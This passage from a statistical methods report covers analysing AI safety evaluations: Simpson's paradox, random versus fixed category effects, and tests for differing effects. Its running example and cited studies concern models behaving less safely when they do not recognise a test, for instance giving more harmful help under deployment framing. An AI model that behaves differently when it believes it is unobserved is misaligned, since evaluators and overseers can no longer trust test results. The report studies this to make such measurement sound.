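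Analysts can lose this protection without noticing. If agentic runs time out more often under the deployment-like prompt and the analyst drops the runs that timed out, the two prompts no longer have the same mix of categories, even though the testers designed them to match. Splitting a matched dataset by awareness can have the same effect, because the model may recognise the test in most runs of one category and few of another. Analysts can find the problem by counting the usable runs for each category and condition.

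### Reversal, masking and shifted weights

People use the name "Simpson's paradox" for several ways in which a pooled figure can mislead. They have different causes and different remedies:

- *Reversal*: the categories all have one sign and the pooled comparison has the other. The two sides must contain different mixes, and standardisation removes the problem.
- *Masking*: some categories have positive effects and others negative ones, which partly or wholly cancel in the average. Masking can occur in a perfectly matched design, as it may with test cues, and the remedy is to publish the category results.
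- *Shifted weights*: a score changes between two test suites because their mixes differ, even if nothing changes within any category. The remedy is to state each suite's mix or reweight both to a common one.

The distinction matters in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, a study of fairness training by Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026). They trained three open-weight models to avoid gender bias, then looked for "bias spillover", an unintended change in other biases. They tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Half of the questions are ambiguous: the text gives too little information, so the correct answer is some version of "unknown". The other half give enough information to pick out a particular person.

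Accuracy over all questions rose after training for every attribute in all three models, but accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three.

| Model | Ambiguous questions (points) | Unambiguous questions (points) | Pooled (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.02 | +25.13 | +6.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.34 | +20.25 | +2.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.41 | +8.75 | +3.18 |

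Paraschou and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but the result is masking rather than a reversal. A reversal would require accuracy to fall on both kinds of question while the pooled figure rose, and accuracy on unambiguous questions rose for every attribute in every model. Their looser usage, which includes relationships that "disappear" when an analyst splits the data, has some precedent. According to Pearl, the early examples by Pearson in 1899 and Yule in 1903 also involved associations that disappeared instead of changing sign.

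Standardisation would change almost nothing here, because BBQ contains equal numbers of both kinds of question and each model received the same questions before and after training. Mistral 7B's mix did change slightly, though, because it often failed to answer in the required format before training. Giving both kinds of question equal weight raises its pooled gain from 6.45 to 7.06 points but still hides the 11-point fall on ambiguous questions.

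The sign of the pooled change depends on BBQ's equal split between ambiguous and disambiguated questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain would become a loss if more than 59% of the questions were ambiguous. The threshold is 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen. The data don't determine the right share, so the claim that "fairness on physical appearance improved" holds only for a particular mix.

The cause of the fall is also uncertain. A model that became more willing to name a person would lose accuracy on ambiguous questions and gain it on the others, whether or not the people it named fitted a stereotype. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the model became more prejudiced or only more willing to name someone. Paraschou and colleagues warn, based on their results, that a pooled score can hide a serious decline, and this holds whatever the cause.

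The weighted-mean rule can also reveal errors. For Qwen and questions about transgender people, the published gains are 13.66 points on ambiguous questions, 3.24 on unambiguous ones and 1.97 pooled. These figures can't all be right, because with 432 questions of each kind the pooled gain must be the average of the other two. The published starting accuracy for ambiguous questions, 83.33%, is the same as the pooled starting accuracy and may be a copying error. A value of about 96.3% would fit the other numbers and reduce the gain on ambiguous questions from 13.66 points to about 0.7.

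*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) gives clearer examples of shifted weights. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, labelled by subject, skill and other attributes. People use both Chatbot Arena and MMLU to summarise a model's general ability, but humanities and social science make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena and more than half of MMLU. The Korean version of MMLU is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a model's lower score in Korean could partly reflect the different mix of subjects.

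The BenchHub team drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, with the subject mix of Chatbot Arena, and with that of another benchmark, MixEval. They repeated each method 100 times and ranked 15 open-weight models. The choice of method changed a model's accuracy by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, it also changed the distribution of ranks significantly in 53.3% of the English comparisons.

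The 53.3% is hard to interpret because it depends on the number of simulated draws, which the team chose. With 10,000 draws instead of 100, even trivial shifts in rank would become statistically significant. The shift of 3 to 5 points is more informative, and it is large enough to matter when competing models are close.

These changes in rank are not Simpson's paradox reversals, because all 15 models answer the same questions in any one draw. Apart from luck in the draw, changing the weights can reorder two models only if each is better than the other in at least one category. Such pairs are common in BenchHub's English data, where 29.5% of pairs change order between science and "art and sports". A set customised for a legal chatbot also ranked a different model first than a general mix did.

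A safety team that compares one model's score on its own suite with another model's published score on a different suite has no such protection. The second model could be safer in every category and still have the higher unsafe rate. Even a single model that is unsafe in 10% of chat requests and 50% of agentic scenarios would have an unsafe rate of 14% on a suite with 90% chat requests and 10% agentic scenarios, and 46% if those shares were reversed. A reader who saw only the two rates would probably conclude that the model had become much worse.

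### The Berkeley admissions case

The most famous example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. An associate dean feared a discrimination lawsuit and asked the statistician Peter Bickel to look at the figures. The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) found no evidence that anyone sued, though many textbooks say someone did.

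Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) examined each department separately, because departments made their own decisions. The six largest had these results:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62.1%) | 89 of 108 (82.4%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63.0%) | 17 of 25 (68.0%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (36.9%) | 202 of 593 (34.1%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33.1%) | 131 of 375 (34.9%) |
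| E | 53 of 191 (27.7%) | 94 of 393 (23.9%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (5.9%) | 24 of 341 (7.0%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (44.5%) | 557 of 1,835 (30.4%) |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments and a slightly lower one in the other two. More than half of the men applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) note in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* that the six departments accounted for over a third of all applicants and that the apparent bias against women is larger in the six combined than across the campus.

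This table is not a strict case of Simpson's paradox, because departments C and E favoured men. The overall gap between men and women reverses only after standardisation, and its size depends heavily on the weights. Weighting each department by its total applicants gives standardised admission rates of 43% for women and 39% for men. Weighting by male applicants gives 51.6% for women and 44.5% for men, and weighting by female applicants gives 30.4% and 30.2%.

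Department A causes most of this variation. Women's admission rate there was 20 points higher than men's, but only 108 women applied, so the department has a large weight in the men's mix and a small one in the women's. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, as quoted by Charpentier, found a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women" across the whole university. All the standardised comparisons contradict the raw 14-point difference in favour of men, but they differ on whether women had a substantial advantage.

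### When the pooled figure is the right one

Lindley and Novick used two stories about the same numbers to show that the split figures aren't always correct.

The first involves 80 patients, 40 of whom received a treatment. Of the treated patients, 50% recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated. But among both men and women, the recovery rate was 10 percentage points higher for the untreated. The treated group did better overall because most of its patients were men, who recovered more often than women with or without the treatment. A doctor should therefore go by the separate results for men and women and avoid the treatment.

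In the other story, treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and sex becomes whether the plant grew tall. The white variety yields more overall but less among both tall plants and short plants. A farmer should plant the white variety, because growing tall is part of how it produces a higher yield. Comparing only plants of the same height would remove that advantage.

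Since the counts are identical in the patient and plant examples, the table alone can't be used to choose between the pooled and split figures. Lindley and Novick explained the difference between the examples through exchangeability, which depends on the past cases that a new patient or plant resembles. Pearl argues that the real difference is causal, because a treatment can't change a patient's sex but a plant's variety can change its height.

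The same reasoning applies to the chat and agentic runs. The testers chose the type of task before the model did anything, so the model's awareness of a test can't change it. But the type of task influences both whether the model recognises a test and how often it acts unsafely. The figures split by task type are therefore the better guide.

Suppose the same counts came from a randomised experiment with two prompts. The "unaware" column holds 1,000 runs with prompt A, and the "aware" column holds 1,000 runs with prompt B. The categories separate runs where the model only replied in text from runs where it started using tools. Prompt B leads the model to use tools in 900 runs instead of 100. The right comparison is between the overall unsafe rates, 14% with prompt A and 36.5% with prompt B, because the prompt itself moved the model into the more dangerous category. Prompt B's lower unsafe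 rate within each category is no reason to prefer it.

Pearl's rule for deciding is the *back-door criterion*. To estimate the effect of a condition on an outcome, an analyst can adjust for a variable if

1. the condition does not affect that variable, and
2. the variable blocks every indirect path that starts with a cause of the condition and leads to the outcome.

In the chat and agentic example, the path runs from awareness back to the type of task and then forward to unsafe behaviour. Holding the type of task fixed blocks this path.

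Splitting results by a category can bias the comparison even when the category was set before testing. Suppose reviewers flag a scenario before testing if its wording is artificial or its stakes are high. Artificial wording makes the model suspect a test, and high stakes make it behave unsafely. If these two features are unrelated overall, they are still related among flagged scenarios, because a flagged scenario with natural wording must have high stakes. Splitting by the flag would therefore make unaware runs look more dangerous than aware ones even if awareness had no effect, whereas the pooled comparison would be correct.

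Berkeley is harder to classify. An applicant's sex may influence which department they apply to, perhaps through their earlier education, so department may be partly a consequence of sex. Adjusting for department is reasonable to test whether departments treated similar men and women differently, although applicants to the same department may still differ in qualifications. The raw figures are relevant to the broader question of how much less likely women were to get a place for any reason, including whatever led them to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

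Some authors dispute how widely the causal account applies. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, argue that confounding can't explain every case of the paradox. *A Fruitful Resolution to Simpson's Paradox via Multiresolution Inference* argues that analysts can deal with its central issues without necessarily invoking causality. This seems right for descriptive questions. A team that wants to predict the unsafe rate for a known mix of requests needs only the category rates and that mix, as long as the rates hold in real use. But the team needs assumptions about causes to work out whether a prompt or the model's awareness changed the model's behaviour.

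Those assumptions can be wrong at any level of detail. Pearl describes an imaginary study in which smokers get better grades than other students overall, worse grades within every age group, and better grades again within every combination of age and parental income. Agentic scenarios probably vary in how dramatic they are, and a finer split could change the +10 or even reverse it. The standardised difference of 7.5 points removes the confounding by type of task, but awareness may not have caused the difference that remains, because nobody assigned awareness to runs at random.

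### Why random intercepts are only a partial repair

In a mixed-effects model, a random intercept for category gives each category its own baseline, but this solves only part of the problem. The model assumes that the intercepts are unrelated to the other predictors, and that assumption fails here because agentic scenarios have both a higher baseline and more aware runs.

The estimate of −22.5 points combines differences within and between categories. Within categories, unaware runs are 7.5 points more unsafe on average. Between categories, more awareness goes with more unsafe behaviour. Chat requests are 10% aware and 9.5% unsafe, while agentic scenarios are 90% aware and 41% unsafe. Taken at face value, a rise of 31.5 points in unsafe behaviour for a rise of 80 points in awareness implies a difference of −39.4 points between unaware and aware runs. An ordinary regression without categories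 gives the within-category difference a weight of 36% and the between-category difference a weight of 64%, which produces the −22.5.

In a linear model with categories of equal size, a random intercept multiplies the weight of the between-category evidence by

λ = σ² / (σ² + nτ²)

where σ² is the variance of single runs within a category, n is the number of runs per category and τ is the standard deviation of the category baselines. More runs per category make λ smaller, but it never reaches zero.

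Suppose an evaluation has many categories, half with the chat rates and half with the agentic ones, and τ is 20 points. The estimated difference between unaware and aware runs is then:

| Runs per category | Estimate with random intercepts (points) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | +7.2 |
| 50 | +2.0 |
| 10 | −8.4 |

With 1,000 runs per category the bias hardly matters. With 50, most of the difference disappears, and with 10 the sign is wrong. Software also has to estimate τ and may underestimate it, because the coefficient for awareness absorbs some of the variation between categories, and that would make the bias worse. Adding random slopes doesn't help, because the model still assumes that the category effects are unrelated to awareness.

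One fix is to use *category fixed effects*, which give each category its own ordinary coefficient instead of treating its effect as a draw from a distribution. The regression then compares runs only within categories, and the estimate in this example is +7.5 whatever the number of runs. The regression gives more weight to categories with an even split of aware and unaware runs, so its estimate can differ from an average standardised to a chosen mix of categories. A category in which every run is aware contributes nothing to the estimate.

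The other repair keeps the random intercepts and adds each category's *group mean*, here its share of aware runs, as a predictor. This predictor accounts for the association between categories, so the coefficient for a run's own awareness reflects only differences within categories. In a linear model this gives the same estimate as fixed effects, and in a logistic model the two estimates are usually close. The analyst can still use partial pooling and random slopes.

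This problem does not affect the earlier analyses of the main invented dataset, because every category there had half its runs under each prompt, so the group mean was the same in every category. The problem arises when an analyst uses measured awareness instead of the prompt as the predictor. It also applies to items, because a random intercept for each item has the same weakness and evaluations often have only five or ten runs per item. An analyst using measured awareness should therefore add each item's share of aware runs to the regression, and report how many items had both aware and unaware runs, since only those items contribute to the comparison within items.

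## Whether the categories are a fixed list or a sample

This report has now given several error bars for the 6-point gap in the main invented evaluation. Which one to use depends on whether the eight categories are the complete list of behaviours that matter or a sample from a longer list.

Suppose a developer cares only about these eight. Anyone repeating the evaluation would write new items for the same categories, so luck enters only through the choice of items. The standard error then uses each item's distance from the average of its own category:

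SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c n_c/(n_c − 1) × Σ_i (d_ic − d̄_c)² ]

Here n_c is the number of items in category c and d̄_c is their average score. The squared deviations from the category averages add up to 95.8, slightly less than the 98.56 from the overall average, because differences between categories no longer count as noise. The standard error is 2.5 points and the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 10.8.

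If the eight categories instead represent a wider set of behaviours that nobody tested, repeating the test would mean drawing new categories as well as new items. Differences in the gap from one category to another therefore add to the sampling error. The standard error is then 3.1 points, and the interval, with the small-sample correction for eight groups, runs from −1.4 to 13.4.

| Quantity | What a repeat would replace | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
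|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in these eight categories | Items | 2.5 | 1.2 to 10.8 |
| Average gap over all categories like these | Items and categories | 3.1 | −1.4 to 13.4 |
| True gap in one new category | Items and categories | 6.3 | −9 to 21 |

The intervals for the two averages are both correct, but for different questions. A report could say without contradiction that the test cue changed the average unsafe rate across these eight categories, and that the data don't establish an average effect across behaviours in general. A reader worried about one untested behaviour needs the much wider interval in the last row, which adds the variance of the true gaps across categories, 30.0, to the variance of the average. This interval is approximate because the 30.0 is estimated from only eight gaps.

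There are also cases in between. If the testers had picked the eight at random from a list of K categories, the variance of the average would be

Var = (1 − 8/K) × 30.0/8 + 48.9/8

where 48.9 is the sampling variance of one category's gap. With K = 8 the standard error is 2.5 points, with K = 16 it is 2.8, and with an unlimited list it is 3.1. Qiu's correction for a benchmark with few templates rests on the same idea.

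### The argument for treating categories as a sample

Psycholinguists had this dispute decades earlier. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised researchers for drawing conclusions about language in general when they had tested whether a result would hold for new participants but not for new words. If 20 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and a few of the verbs happen to be hard, nearly everyone will be slower on the verbs. A test across participants will then find a highly significant difference, which might vanish with another 20 verbs.

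Clark's remedy combines two test statistics, F₁ from an analysis across participants and F₂ from one across words:

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

The result is smaller than either, so it is large only when the evidence is consistent across both people and words. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the problem to Coleman in 1964. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that the separate tests can give false positives at least ten times too often in extreme cases. They also found that min F′ is very conservative when items vary little. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, later argued for using multilevel models instead of these tests.

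Tal Yarkoni's *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) extends the argument to everything a study holds constant, including its task, instructions and experimenters. One of his examples is a replication project on whether describing a robber's face makes witnesses worse at recognising it. Dozens of laboratories took part, but they all used the same video. More participants would have made the estimate for that video more precise without showing whether the effect occurs with other videos.

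Yarkoni objects to a mismatch between the statistical model and the claim, so researchers can fix it by changing either. Safety testers who write "the model behaves worse when it sees no sign of a test" are claiming something about more than the eight categories they tested, and usually about more than one wording of the cue. They can widen the interval to allow for new categories, or name the eight in the claim. If they used only one cue, they have to limit the claim to that cue, because no analysis can estimate variation between cues from just one.

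### The argument for a fixed list

Testers choose categories such as lying, fraud and weapons because a policy names them or because the harm would be serious, not at random. It is also hard to say what "all categories like these" includes. The sampling model requires that untested categories differ from tested ones only by chance. If testers started with the categories where they expected large gaps, the untested ones probably have smaller gaps. The estimate of 6 points would then probably be too high for the full set, and widening the interval around it would not correct that.

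Clark's defenders can reply that experimenters don't choose words at random either, and that readers will generalise from the results anyway. On this view, the wider interval is a lower bound on the uncertainty about untested behaviours. That seems a fair reason to report it, as long as readers don't assume it guarantees 95% coverage for harms that no one has defined.

Another objection is that matching or counterbalancing the words often makes Clark's correction unnecessary, as Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) argued in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*. In the invented evaluation, pairing the prompts removes the effect of different category baselines, but the gaps still vary between categories, which is why the two intervals differ.

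Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, classifies each part of an evaluation as fixed or random by how researchers choose it. He treats items and prompt wordings as random because he wants to draw conclusions about others that researchers might have used. He treats language models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of models. By that rule, most safety categories are fixed.

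Messing's results also show that an interval can be too wide for the claim. He calls judge models fixed, but his formula for the error of an average adds the variance between judges, as if the conclusion should extend to new judges. He notes that for a fixed panel of judges, this makes nominal 95% intervals cover the true value 99% to 100% of the time. The interval from −1.4 to 13.4 would likewise be too wide for testers who need to know only about their eight categories, and using it could lead them to dismiss a real gap in behaviours they had tested.

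### Random items within fixed categories

Many analysts treat the items as a sample but the categories as a fixed list. They give each category its own fixed coefficient for the gap, then average the eight gaps with stated weights. This analysis produced the interval from 1.2 to 10.8. It requires no assumption about how gaps are distributed across categories, but it doesn't estimate the gap for a ninth category.

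*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) similarly includes a random intercept for each prompt in its regressions and fits separate accuracy models for two safety-related benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench, instead of treating them as draws from a population of benchmarks.

By contrast, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) uses random intercepts for nine subtests and 428 items to compare versions of Google's Gemini. A claim about how the versions differ on new subtests would also need random slopes for version.

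### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

The same question arises for test items. It is central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published as NIST AI 800-3. The report defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalised accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to those. Its evaluation covered 22 language models on three benchmarks.

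NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares three ways of estimating these quantities:

- The simple average uses the ordinary standard error for independent questions.
- The regression-free method uses repeated runs of each question, with a standard error suited to the chosen kind of accuracy.
- The generalised linear mixed model, a mixed-effects model for outcomes such as right or wrong, also estimates the difficulty of each question.

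For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gives intervals that are too wide because it treats differences between questions as noise, even though the questions are fixed. For generalised accuracy, its intervals are valid, but repeated runs make them narrower. The mixed-effects model narrows them further but requires more assumptions. Keller and colleagues say it estimates uncertainty correctly if analysts specify it well, which is a demanding condition.

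NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. One model can be reliably better on the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, while the other might well do better on a fresh set of similar questions. The same applies to categories in the invented evaluation, where the gap is significant for the eight categories (p ≈ 0.015) but not for categories in general (p = 0.10).

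Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, show why the distinction affects how testers should allocate their runs. A set of models averaged about 83% on both. On word problems about small tables, their scores were fairly consistent on any one question but varied a lot between questions. On judging whether arguments are valid, their scores varied less between questions but were less consistent on any one question. More runs per question would therefore help more on the argument task, and more questions would help more on the table task.

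The invented testers can't make this separation because they ran each item only once per prompt. If only the 400 items mattered, the standard error would be between zero and about 2.5 points. It would be zero if every item always got the same verdict under a given prompt, and about 2.5 if every item had the same true gap and verdicts differed only by chance.

### How much the groups matter in real data

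Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured variation between groups in 29,923 runs of AI agents. The runs cover 54 language models on 9 benchmarks with 1,117 tasks, using 13 *scaffolds*, the software through which a model uses tools. The tasks test capability, not safety, but the statistical problem is the same. A Bayesian regression treated models, benchmarks, tasks, scaffolds and most of their combinations as random, with these results among others:

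| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| Model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Model on a particular benchmark | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Model with a particular scaffold | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.61 |
| Model with a particular scaffold on a particular benchmark | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 |

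Benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, but those differences cancel in comparisons between models that face the same tasks, just as category baselines cancel out of the gap. Models' advantages on particular benchmarks remain, and their standard deviation is two thirds of the standard deviation between models overall, so a model that is better on average can easily be worse on one benchmark.

The intervals also support the objection that a handful of groups is too few to estimate the spread between them. With 1,117 tasks, the regression estimates the spread between tasks to within about 7%, but with nine benchmarks, the upper limit of the interval for the spread between benchmarks is three times the lower limit.

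Hardy and colleagues summarise a design by its *reliability*, the share of the variance in models' scores that reflects lasting differences between models. For one scaffold and unlimited tasks on each of B benchmarks, their formula becomes

reliability = σ²_M / [ σ²_M + σ²_MS + (σ²_MB + σ²_MBS) / B ]

where M stands for model, S for scaffold and B in the subscripts for benchmark. The estimates in the table give about 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.76 for nine. For a fixed number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project 0.44 if the tasks all come from one benchmark and 0.75 if they come from nine. Even unlimited tasks on one benchmark would do far worse than a modest number spread over nine.

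They also analysed each benchmark separately. In these analyses, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. The small number of scaffolds, two or three per benchmark, limited reliability. They conclude that testers should find out which source of variation limits a claim before adding more tasks.

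For a claim about categories in general, spreading the invented evaluation over more categories also narrows the interval more than doubling the items does. If the average gap and the spread stay as they are, doubling the items in the eight categories to 800 would give an interval from −0.2 to 12.2, which still includes zero. Spreading the original 400 items over 20 categories would give 0.2 to 11.8, which excludes zero. But each category would then have only 20 items and a standard error of about 11 points, so the table would be nearly useless for decisions about a single behaviour.

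Differences between categories can be small. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differences between items within categories account for 72.2% of the variance of the average score, and differences between categories account for only 7.7%. These figures describe baseline accuracy, so they don't show how much the effect of a test cue would vary between categories.

### Labelled categories may not be the real groups

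Both intervals treat the eight labels as separate categories. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with contributors from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. *Item response theory* predicts each answer from the model's underlying ability, the item's difficulty and how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers estimated abilities separately for each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for a smaller number of common factors.

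One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They preferred three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Automatic metric or classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

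The five benchmarks labelled "harm refusal" (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench) are spread over all three factors. Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01), so Do-Not-Answer seems to measure something quite different from HarmBench despite the shared label.

The factors also correspond to the scoring methods. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by looking for set phrases, and they form their own factor, so part of the grouping may come from the scorers and not from the models' behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names only summarise the pattern, and say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three. The study provides stronger evidence against trusting the labels than for replacing them with these factors.

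Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, provide some evidence that category labels carry information. They used 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench items to predict results they had held back. The best statistical model with a single dimension had a log-loss of 0.322, where lower is better. Using dimensions that the software found without labels reduced this to about 0.28, and using HarmBench's seven harm domains reduced it to 0.255.

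But three types of request did almost as well, at 0.258: direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Apart from copyright, models' scores on the seven domains often correlated at 0.65 to 0.85. How a request is made may matter about as much as the kind of harm it concerns.

If the eight invented categories formed only two or three groups, the interval from −1.4 to 13.4 would be too narrow for a claim about behaviours in general. The multiplier for the standard error rises from 2.36 with eight groups to 4.30 with three and 12.7 with two. But neither study shows how many groups to assume here, because they group benchmarks and items by how models differ in overall performance. A test cue could affect two behaviours differently even if the same models do well on both.

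### What would settle it in a given evaluation

Testers can resolve most of the disagreement by writing down the estimand before they see the results. They should specify the categories, their weights, and what a repeat of the evaluation would replace. To decide whether a claim needs the wider interval, they can ask whether results from a ninth category could contradict it. That is possible for "the model is less safe in deployment", which therefore needs the wider interval, but not for "the average gap across these eight categories is positive".

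Testers can check the broader claim by holding some categories out of the analysis. Hardy and colleagues compared their model rankings with four outside benchmarks, after removing closely related benchmarks from their own data. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages zero for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.79 for rankings from the regression and 0.46 for rankings by simple average score. This advantage is promising but not established, because each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models and every interval for the improvement included zero.

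Leaving out categories that the analyst has already seen is less informative. Predicting the gap in each of the eight invented categories from the average gap in the other seven gives a typical error of 9.5 points. Sampling noise alone would produce about 7.5 points, and eight categories are too few to tell those figures apart.

New categories would be better, but one isn't enough. A single new category with 50 items could show a gap from about −16 to +28 points without contradicting the sampling model. Eight new categories of 50 items each would be far more useful, because if the average gap and its spread stayed the same, the interval for categories in general would run from 1.3 to 10.7 points. That is slightly narrower than the original interval for the fixed list.

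Testers can also make the sampling assumption true by writing a long list of behaviours before they build the test, then picking at random which ones to include. If they listed 40 behaviours, picked 20 and wrote 20 items for each, the standard error for the whole list would be about 2.6 points. The conclusion would then extend to the untested half of the list, but not to behaviours missing from the list.

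## Whether the effect of a test cue is one effect or several that cancel

An average gap near zero can mean that the test cue has almost no effect in any category, or that it makes the model safer in some and less safe in others. Suppose four of the eight invented categories had a true gap of +10 points and the other four −10. In four categories the model would be 10 points less safe in use than in testing, but the average gap would be zero, with a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +5. A reader who saw only that result would conclude that the cue hardly matters.

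This is masking, and a matched design doesn't prevent it. Chance differences between categories are also easy to mistake for masking, because each gap is measured on only 50 items. If the true gap were 6 points in every category, two or more of the eight observed gaps would still be negative about half the time.

### Why differing p-values don't show differing effects

In the invented dataset, the rates with and without the cue differed by 20 points for lying to the user (p = 0.013 in an exact test) and by 16 points for hiding errors (p = 0.057). The difference between these two gaps is 4 points, with a standard error of about 10, so the results are not good evidence that the cue affects lying but not hiding errors.

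Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern (2006) make this point in the title of their paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. In their example, two studies estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the two effects do not differ significantly, because the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.

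An analyst who wants to claim a difference has to test the difference:

z = (g₁ − g₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the two gaps. Lying and weapons, the two extremes of the table, differ by 24 points, with a p-value of 0.015. This p-value is too small because the analyst chose the pair after seeing the results. If all eight true gaps were equal, the largest of the 28 pairwise differences would still reach 24 points about 23% of the time.

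*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) properly compares the effects of two kinds of sentence in a model's reasoning, those that describe the situation as a test of capabilities and those that describe it as a test of safety. Capability-test sentences raised refusal by 0.77 points, which was not significant, while safety-test sentences raised it by 3.94 points, which was. The paper then tested the 3.17-point difference directly (p = 0.0009). The result needs caution because it covers only runs in which the model did not mention evaluation again, and those runs may be unusual.

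### Testing for spread and for opposite signs

For more than two categories, the standard test of whether the true gaps are equal uses *Cochran's Q*:

Q = Σ (g_c − ḡ)² / SE_c²

where g_c is the gap in category c and ḡ is the average gap, weighted by precision. If the true gaps are equal, Q averages about one less than the number of categories. In the invented dataset Q is 11.3 on 7 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.13. The excess over 7 is 38% of Q, which is the shrinkage factor from the partial pooling. (Garg and colleagues also report a "Cochran Q test", but theirs is a different procedure for repeated yes-or-no outcomes on the same prompts.)

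A p-value of 0.13 is poor evidence that the gaps are equal. If their true standard deviation were 5.5 points, Q would be significant only about 27% of the time with this many items. If the gaps cancelled severely, with four at +10 points and four at −10, Q would be significant about 85% of the time.

Q doesn't show whether the gaps differ in size or in sign. The *Gail-Simon test*, which Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon devised for clinical trials in 1985, tests whether there are true effects on both sides of zero. The analyst adds up (g_c / SE_c)² separately for the positive and the negative gaps, then compares the smaller sum with a critical value, which is 9.3 for eight categories. In the invented dataset, the positive sum is 16.8 and the negative sum, from privacy and weapons, is only 0.4.

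There is therefore suggestive evidence that the effect differs between categories, but no support for a reversal. A single category of 50 items would need an observed gap of around −20 points to reach the critical value by itself, so a modest true reversal on weapons could easily go unnoticed.

### Opposite shifts in different models

Most of the evidence on cancellation compares models instead of categories, but the statistical question is the same. Burnat and Davidson wrote each of their 20 items in two ways, put three framings on each version, and sampled seven answers to every prompt, which made 840 answers per model. The items ranged from requests for malware to a plot summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. These are the results for five instruction-trained models, in percentage points with p-values in brackets:

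| Model | Refusal, evaluation minus deployment | Gap in harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Instruct | +4.3 (0.141) | +3.6 (0.024) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −15.0 (0.003) | −12.1 (0.003) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −8.9 (0.054) | −9.3 (0.005) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 (0.001) | −17.5 (0.005) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −7.1 (0.093) | 0.0 (0.844) |

OLMo was the only model that behaved more cautiously under the evaluation framing. Burnat and Davidson tested directly whether each of the other four models responded differently from OLMo, rather than comparing the p-values in the table. They found a significant difference on refusal for all four and on harmful help for three.

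This is good evidence that the models differ, at least with the original judge, but weaker evidence that they shift in opposite directions. Mistral could differ from OLMo even if the framing had no effect on OLMo. OLMo's increase in refusal is not significant. Its gap in harmful help comes from six items that all moved the same way, while the other 14 did not change. A test on the ranks of the item differences gives p = 0.024 for this gap, but the paper's clustered regression gives p = 0.175. In a rough Gail-Simon calculation, these p-values give about 5 and 2 respectively on OLMo's side, both below the critical value of 6.5 for five groups.

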